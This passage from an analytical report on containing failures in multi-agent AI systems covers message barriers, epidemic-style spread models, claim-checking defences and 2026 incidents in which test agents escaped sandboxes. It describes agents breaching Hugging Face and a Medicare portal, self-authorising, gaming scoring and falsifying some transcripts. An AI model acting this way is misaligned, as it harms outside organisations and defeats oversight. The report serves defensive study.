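| Staged release | a faulty update reaching every domain at once | a fault that appears only after the last stage |
| Outside stop | further actions by an agent that has gone wrong | effects that have already left its domain |

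Agents have to exchange messages, so the messages need their own barrier. Reid and colleagues recommend fixed forms instead of free text. In their travel example, an empty departure airport field prompts the booking agent to ask for the missing information. A form cannot ensure that a completed field is correct, so the mail agent could still pass on a wrong date in the right format.

Releasing a new model or policy to all five agents on the same day exposes them all to any fault in it. In a staged release, if the mail agent gets the update a week before the others, a fault that shows up within that week affects only one domain. A fault in closing the monthly accounts could still go unnoticed until every agent had the update.

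Rate limits and an outside stop work by reducing the number of agents that a failure can reach. Wu, Ying and colleagues adapt a measure from the study of epidemics, which researchers have long applied to malware, as *Reachability, Not Observation* (2026) notes. In its simplest form,

R₀ = d × q,

where d is the average number of agents to which an affected agent passes its state before it recovers or someone stops it, and q is the chance that a recipient carries on the bad behaviour. If R₀ is below 1, the expected total number of affected agents is 1/(1 − R₀), including the first.

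Suppose, purely for illustration, that an affected agent hands work to two others per hour, someone stops it after an hour, and q is 0.4. Then R₀ is 0.8 and the expected total is five. Stopping the agent after half an hour, or halving its rate of handoffs, reduces R₀ to 0.4 and the total to about 1.7. A more careful model would lower q instead. Wu, Ying and colleagues did not measure R₀ for any real group of agents, and they warn that it can't be calculated from their test results.

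*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) warns that a compromise can spread through several agents too fast for a person to stop it manually. But the spread also depends on things defenders can cut off, such as reachable machines and usable credentials. An automatic stop could therefore disconnect an agent and revoke its credentials when it exceeds a limit. Reid and colleagues suggest first slowing the agents and then pausing the whole system, while keeping the exact triggers secret so that agents cannot learn to stay just below them.

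The stopping mechanism also has to be out of the agent's reach. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes containment enforced from outside the virtual machines that held the test agents. Some of those agents had modified their own code after failed attempts.

Stopping the mail agent does not cancel a payment that another agent has queued, or remove a false note from shared memory. The manufacturer also needs to be able to restore earlier versions and find out where the failure began. Finding the source can be hard, because the agent whose output changes most may only be passing on another agent's error. Yu and colleagues disabled one agent in a group and tested ways of identifying it. Choosing the agent whose output changed most was correct in 43% of cases. Subtracting the effects that each agent had inherited raised this to 77%.

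### Detecting a failure and blocking it

Xie and colleagues also built a barrier for messages. Their software splits each message into claims and compares them with claims it has already confirmed. It sends contradictory claims back for correction, and either verifies uncertain ones or marks them as unverified. Its light, medium and strict settings differ in how many uncertain claims it verifies.

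The table compares it with three other defences, with results averaged over three toolkits and several kinds of planted error. Tokens here are units of text, not credentials. The last two columns cover only runs that produced a usable, uncorrupted result.

| Defence | Corruption avoided | Usable and uncorrupted | Tokens per run | Seconds per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents review their own work | 32% | 32% | 12,749 | 92 |
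| Claim checker, light | 89% | 88% | 21,227 | 150 |
| Claim checker, medium | 93% | 91% | 30,844 | 180 |
| Claim checker, strict | 94% | 93% | 57,610 | 218 |
| AGrail, which checks whole messages | 79% | 11% | 19,902 | 99 |
| Control-flow guard, which checks who may pass work to whom | 76% | 16% | 13,323 | 65 |

AGrail and the control-flow guard prevented most corruption, but mainly by keeping the work from being finished. Their overhead looks low because the last two columns leave out failed runs. If a failed run uses as many tokens as a successful one, AGrail needs about 181,000 tokens for each usable result, compared with about 24,000 for the light claim checker.

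The strict setting uses nearly three times as many tokens as the light one and gains five percentage points. Some results fall below the averages. In one toolkit, the light setting avoided corruption in only 58.3% of runs when the planted claim appeared to have official backing.

When Xie and colleagues let the checker detect bad claims but not block them, 3.1% of runs avoided corruption, compared with 2.2% with no defence. The checker also used almost five times as many tokens. A manufacturer that only logs suspicious messages between its agents can expect a good record of how a failure spread, but little protection against it.

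The checker verified uncertain claims against a knowledge base the team had built for the tests. A company would rarely have one with the right answer to everything its agents discuss, so more claims would probably stay uncertain.

### What separation costs

Strict separation makes it harder for agents to finish tasks that need several tools. IsolateGPT, an earlier system, puts each tool in a compartment with its own language model, and a central model assigns the work. In tests by Ji and colleagues, this reduced task success by up to 34% compared with an unprotected agent, and raised false alarms on up to 20% of tasks that needed several tools. SEAgent, which tracks flows between tools instead of isolating each one, came much closer to the unprotected agent. Ji and colleagues developed SEAgent themselves, but the result makes sense, since IsolateGPT has to pass each compartment's findings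 to the others.

The manufacturer would also have to pay for five sets of credentials, networks and logs, and for staff to maintain them. Using different models in different domains reduces shared mistakes but requires more contracts and testing. Different models can still make the same mistake, as when agents from more than one company searched for the imaginary contact list.

People work around slow boundaries. If the production planner has to wait a day for a delivery date to cross between networks, she may ask Ben to text it to her, and the message will bypass every enforcement point. Similarly, temporary errors in the ToolPrivBench tests led agents to switch to more powerful tools, and an agent can mistake a blocked connection for another such error. Telling the agent why the connection is blocked and giving it an approved alternative should make a workaround less likely.

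### When a boundary moves the failure

A boundary can also move a failure instead of stopping it. IsolateGPT's compartments leave the central model responsible for planning all the work, and Ji and colleagues showed that false material in a database could still mislead the system. Similarly, if the manufacturer sends all traffic between its five agents through one gateway, it closes many routes, but a fault in the gateway's policy then affects every domain. The gateway therefore needs stricter testing and fewer administrators than the systems it connects.

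A rate limit of 20 orders an hour restricts what a hijacked ordering agent can buy, but it also delays urgent orders when a supplier fails and the manufacturer has to replace 200 deliveries in a morning. The manufacturer could let a person raise the limit for a few hours, but the protection would then depend on that person's judgment.

The failure can also spread to another company. If the manufacturer blocks a hostile message at its own boundary and tells nobody, the supplier's agents may keep sending it to other customers. Reid and colleagues point out that when a compromise spreads between organisations, each may see only a small local anomaly. Because neither company can stop the other's agents, they need to agree beforehand on whom to call and which connections each will close.

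## What did the breaches of 2026 show?

During 2026, AI agents repeatedly got into the systems of organisations that had never agreed to deal with them. In most known cases, the agents belonged to large AI developers that were training or testing them. The affected organisations often learned of the intrusion only when the developer told them.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The most serious known case involved Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and datasets. In July, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well agents can find and use weaknesses in software. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with no internet access. The agents had to install software, so OpenAI let them use an internal package service, which could reach the internet.

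The boundary between agents and the boundary around the test looked separate, but both depended on that one service, and both failed. The service was a shared point of failure, like the common password in the five-domain model. The agents used it to exchange messages and then to get onto the internet. There they found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed. From 11 to 13 July they used these credentials, together with previously unknown flaws, to get into Hugging Face's production systems.

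OpenAI invited two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, to investigate. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board to send each other more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack. These attackers were at most a few per cent of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched, but more than half of those that found the board.

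Many of these agents had tasks that may have been impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from those 198. The agents soon worked out how to produce the right answers without doing the tasks, but they believed the scoring software would also check their methods. Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, while OpenAI puts more emphasis on the search for solutions. The attack gained the agents nothing, because OpenAI's version of the test did not check methods.

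Some agents recognised that they had no permission. A few left the board, and one paused because its task did not cover attacking a real company. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the paused agent treated this as authorisation and carried on. It had in effect created its own approval step, but any agent on the board could give the approval.

According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, took full control of at least one machine, and downloaded four private code repositories. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reports that the only customer content they reached was five datasets that seem to relate to the tests. Hugging Face said that most of the roughly 17,600 recorded actions failed (Fortune, 2026).

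Several inner boundaries held. One agent obtained a machine's temporary credentials, but the system refused its requests for secrets from the wider cluster. Another altered a private code repository, but the change never reached a released product. Agents also took over a customer's application on Modal, a cloud platform, without breaking into the platform itself.

Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July, according to the blogger Dubach. The attack may also have stopped partly because many of the agents' runs had ended early on 12 July, though Wijk and colleagues do not know why they ended. OpenAI played no part in stopping the attack, since it did not yet know that its agents were responsible.

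### Warnings before the attack

OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several warning signs, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports. OpenAI's technical report gives the dates:

- **Late May:** an internal team saw an agent using a message board and saw agents reaching the internet when they should not have.
- **27 June:** a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and the package service, but the staff on call advised that the test did not have to stop.
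- **5 July:** the package service had broken down, and responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the routes it knew about.
- **7 July:** OpenAI resumed the tests.
- **8 July:** agents got back onto the internet through the same service, using a different flaw.
- **19 July:** another alert, this time about OpenAI's own infrastructure, led to the investigation that uncovered the attack.

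Software detected the problem on 27 June, two weeks before the agents entered Hugging Face, but the people who looked at the alert let the test continue. OpenAI says that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the significance of the message board, so what some staff had seen apparently did not reach the people who could have acted on it.

The repair on 5 July closed specific vulnerabilities but left the agents connected to the same shared service. Stopping a run did not remove what its agents had left behind, and on 19 July, agents using a different model found material from earlier runs and used it to regain administrator control of the package service. During the clean-up, OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 repositories they had used for messages.

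Investigators also could not assume every record was accurate, since a log is weaker evidence if the agent it describes can change it. Wijk and colleagues evaluated transcripts and found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of them.

### Other cases

Anthropic disclosed in July that Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model had broken into three organisations, with the earliest incidents in April. According to Hindustan Times' *The two kinds of AI attacker CERT-In flagged*, the company had reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and said Claude had used only basic techniques. Anthropic disclosed another incident in September. The same month, the press reported that Google's Gemini had reached the internet during a test of its hacking abilities and broken into three companies. Metz, Stone and Bleiberg's *OpenAI's models accessed US govt websites including US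 census and SEC data* also names Meta among the developers whose models have hacked outside systems.

The table compares the cases with enough public detail. "Unclear" means that the public accounts cited here do not settle the point.

| Case | Boundary that failed | What lay beyond | What limited the spread | Who noticed | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI agents, July) | The sandbox, then Hugging Face's access controls | Production systems, credentials, five customer datasets | Hugging Face cut off access, and some inner boundaries held | Hugging Face | 9 days from entry until OpenAI told it whose agents they were |
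| Medicare statistics portal (OpenAI agent, June) | The portal's access controls | Program files, settings and file names | The portal was separate from the main Medicare system | OpenAI, in a later review | 83 days until OpenAI told the government |
| German software wiki (OpenAI agents) | Limits on writing to outside websites | Public pages, on which agents left about 17,000 posts | Unclear | OpenAI staff and outside researchers | Unclear for the owner, and the public heard from the researchers first |
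| Three organisations (Anthropic models, from April) | The test's separation from real systems | The organisations' infrastructure | Unclear | One of the three, and Anthropic in a later review | About three months or more from the earliest incident to public disclosure |
| Three companies (Google model) | The test's separation from the internet | The companies' systems | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
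| Indian organisations (models from unnamed developers) | Access controls weakened by exposed credentials and broad cloud permissions | Business records, including personal data | Unclear | The developers, in later reviews | Unclear |

In four of these six cases, the public accounts do not explain what kept the damage from spreading. The agent may have had no reason to go further, its run may have ended, or another boundary may have stopped it. These explanations have very different implications for security, but readers cannot tell them apart from a report that only describes how far the agent got.

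### How long owners waited to be told

The Medicare case has the clearest record, because the Australian government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses to reconstruct what happened. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. It failed to get non-public data from a national health institute, then broke into a Medicare portal that publishes statistics.

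OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, 54 days later. It emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September, after another 29 days. (The often-quoted total of 84 days counts from the US date, 18 June, to the Australian date of the email.)

The first part of the delay is easier to understand, because OpenAI found the incident while reviewing billions of runs and nobody had known to look for it. Metz and colleagues report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later said the company had not moved as fast as it would like and was prioritising cases by severity. That may explain the slow review of the logs, but it is a weaker excuse for waiting four weeks after documenting a break-in at a government agency.

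There were delays on the Australian side too. OpenAI sent its email to an inbox for security tips from the public, where nobody saw it for almost 36 hours. Services Australia confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September, and the Prime Minister's office heard about the incident nine days after the email arrived. A named contact at each organisation would have avoided at least some of these delays.

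The harm appears to have been small. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had read patient records, and the government said the main Medicare system was not affected. But Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the portal had clearly told the agent "no" and the agent had found a way around it, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The agent had a mundane research task, but it treated a refusal as an obstacle, much as agents treated errors in the ToolPrivBench tests.

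Hugging Face got an answer much sooner, partly because it was already investigating. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face announced the breach, OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's own data was affected. Three days later, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored elsewhere and contacted the company again. Hugging Face recognised two of them as credentials it had already replaced, and the companies realised they might be investigating the same incident. Each held part of the evidence, and neither could have identified the attacker as quickly alone.

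In the German wiki case, by contrast, outside researchers found about 17,000 posts by agents on a site that had received around 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Nolan (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters had written about it, and that some OpenAI employees had known for weeks. OpenAI then promised to publish a framework for reporting misbehaviour by its models.

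By 25 September, OpenAI had notified dozens of outside organisations about possible effects on their systems, according to MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity*. The notices covered break-ins as well as cases where agents had made a service less available or left posts on a website that someone had to clean up.

Incidents like those on US government websites can be hard to classify. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's systems carried out unexpected activity on US govt websites* reports that one agent used login credentials it had found online to read Census Bureau data that was already public. Another tried to hack the Education Department's website and failed, according to the AI security company Transluce. OpenAI says none of the incidents on US government sites was a breach, which is fair if a breach requires access to non-public data. But both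 agents overreached, whether or not they caused harm, because the first used someone else's authority and the second tried to get past a security control.

### What the Indian advisory found

On 15 October, India's computer emergency response team, CERT-In, issued an advisory rated "critical" and titled *AI Agents as Attack Vectors*. AI developers had told the agency that their models had reached the live systems of Indian organisations during research and testing. CERT-In did not name the developers. ETV Bharat's *CERT-In Warns of AI Agents Accessing Indian Firms' Systems, Confidential Data* (2026) reports that the agents had read business records, including personal data.

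Press accounts differ on how many of the affected organisations detected the access. Mint's *CERT-In issues critical alert after autonomous AI agents access live systems* (2026) says that none did, while Aryan's *Cert-In advisory on AI calls for tighter cybersecurity controls* (2026) says that most were unaware of it. Hindustan Times quotes CERT-In as saying that the organisations "could not detect the unauthorised access on their own", which fits Mint's account.

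Even so, these cases don't establish a detection rate of zero, because CERT-In learned of them from developers that had searched their own logs. An Indian company that noticed an intruder in June might have reported an ordinary attack without knowing that an AI agent was responsible, and its case might then never have been included in this group. The pattern is weaker in Anthropic's cases, where one of the three victims had noticed something.

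The victims missed the access, probably because each login looked legitimate. The agents had used credentials and connection settings that the organisations had left exposed, so an enforcement point that checks only whether a credential is valid would have let them in. To detect the agents, the organisations would have had to notice unusual activity from a valid account.

Hugging Face managed this with software that uses language models to sort through security signals. Investigating the attack was harder. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company first sent its records to commercial AI models, but their safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the requests. The company then ran GLM-5.2, a model with publicly available weights, on its own computers, which also kept stolen credentials from leaving the company.

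CERT-In recommends keeping logs for at least 180 days. With a shorter period, an organisation may have nothing to examine when a notice arrives. Services Australia, for example, would have lost the records of the Medicare incident if it had kept logs for only 60 days.

The advisory also covers criminals who deliberately use agents. In one financially motivated campaign, agents cut the time between first access and final damage from days to a few hours. Victims that had fixed only some of their weaknesses suffered larger attacks within days. Similarly, in the Hugging Face case, agents were back on the internet a day after OpenAI resumed its tests.

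### How much the cases prove

Most of these breaches happened in unusual conditions. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that its customers' agents run with, to measure what the models could do. An internal model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents carried out most of the Hugging Face attack. The agent in the Medicare case also lacked the usual safeguards, and Anthropic's July cases came from misconfigured tests. A company that uses a released model for purchasing should not expect the same rate of break-ins.

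The behaviour also occurred outside hacking tests. The Medicare agent was looking up health spending. In May, the agents that first misused OpenAI's package service were trying to fill in a spreadsheet and find a protein database file. When they could not reach the material they needed, they looked for other ways to get it. Purchasing agents will also encounter missing files and refused requests.

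Few of the reports give a rate. Anthropic's figures amount to about one organisation breached per 47,000 test runs reviewed. The UK AI Security Institute reported 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%, although with so few runs the true share could be roughly 5% to 14%. The rates differ so much partly because Anthropic counted real organisations, while an unsanctioned action need not affect anyone outside the test. Neither rate applies to ordinary business use.

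The 290 public reports of coding agents that Zhong and colleagues collected reflect ordinary use more closely, but people choose what to report in these cases too. METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder. These collections show that the problem extends beyond one developer, but they cannot show how often an agent goes wrong per task.

Disclosure also depends on who looks for incidents and what they choose to publish. OpenAI has the longest list of known incidents, but it has also carried out a very large review. A developer that has not searched its logs will have fewer incidents to disclose, even if its agents behave no better. OpenAI generally withholds the names of the organisations it notifies, so outsiders cannot easily check its accounts against the victims' accounts.

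Developers have reasons not to disclose breaches. Schneier asks why nobody has charged OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and compares the incident with the Morris worm, a 1988 experiment that spread out of control. The question is reasonable, but a developer that expects to be prosecuted for what it discloses may be less willing to search its logs.

The independent investigation of the Hugging Face attack had limits. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI. The company set the period they could examine and could redact non-public information. They took no payment, but they used around $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They relied on AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable", to analyse the transcripts because there were so many long ones. They also say they considered that their report might discourage other companies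 from inviting investigators in, though they stand by their conclusions. Their central findings are still better supported than most claims about these breaches, because they had the agents' messages and more than a thousand transcripts.

Boundaries that work get less attention. The Hugging Face reports mention refused requests and an intact cloud platform only because something larger had gone wrong. When a sandbox stops an agent on its first attempt, there is usually no victim to notify and no news story. Public cases are therefore poor evidence of how often boundaries hold, although they are good evidence of how boundaries fail.

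### What the developers changed

OpenAI gave the most detailed public account of its changes. It removed the package service from the affected research environment and now requires high-risk code to run inside virtual machines. Separate network controls around the sandbox and the wider cluster limit what those machines can reach. OpenAI is also adding controls that should stop a compromised program from changing its own network boundary. These are sensible responses to the July failures because they leave fewer barriers dependent on a single service.

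OpenAI also now uses software to monitor the reasoning of agents that use tools during reinforcement learning and evaluation, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under that rule, the test would probably have stopped on 27 June if someone had rated the alert as severe.

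Other organisations made smaller changes. Hugging Face closed the routes the agents had used, replaced credentials, and set up alerts that reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week (the attack had run over a weekend). The Australian government decided to move the data from its old Medicare portal to a better-protected site. CERT-In advised developers to block all outgoing traffic that a test does not need, and to do so in the network rather than by instructing the model. It also recommended artificial targets and test credentials.

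OpenAI offers three pieces of evidence that its safeguards help. In preliminary experiments, giving agents the instructions and surrounding software from OpenAI's products made them more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure outside their task. Its automated reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it was tested on. Its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face.

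If a hundredfold reduction had applied evenly in July, about 7 agents would have attacked instead of 700, and they would have had far fewer others to learn from. But a test of what a model can do without safeguards cannot rely on those safeguards for containment, so the sandbox has to contain the model by itself.

The claim about monitoring is less impressive than it sounds, because OpenAI used lessons from the incident to improve the monitors in its investigation, and a monitor with those improvements should do well on the same incident. An alert a day before the attack would also have come much later than the 27 June alert, which OpenAI's staff saw. The rule about pausing therefore matters at least as much as the new monitor, but OpenAI's experiments did not test whether people follow it.

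The remedies were outside the scope of Wijk and colleagues' investigation. The published evidence that the changes work comes mainly from OpenAI and consists of experiments and reconstructions. These reports describe only one repair that agents later tested in practice. It was made in early July and lasted about a day after the tests resumed. According to The Decoder, METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the companies' findings.
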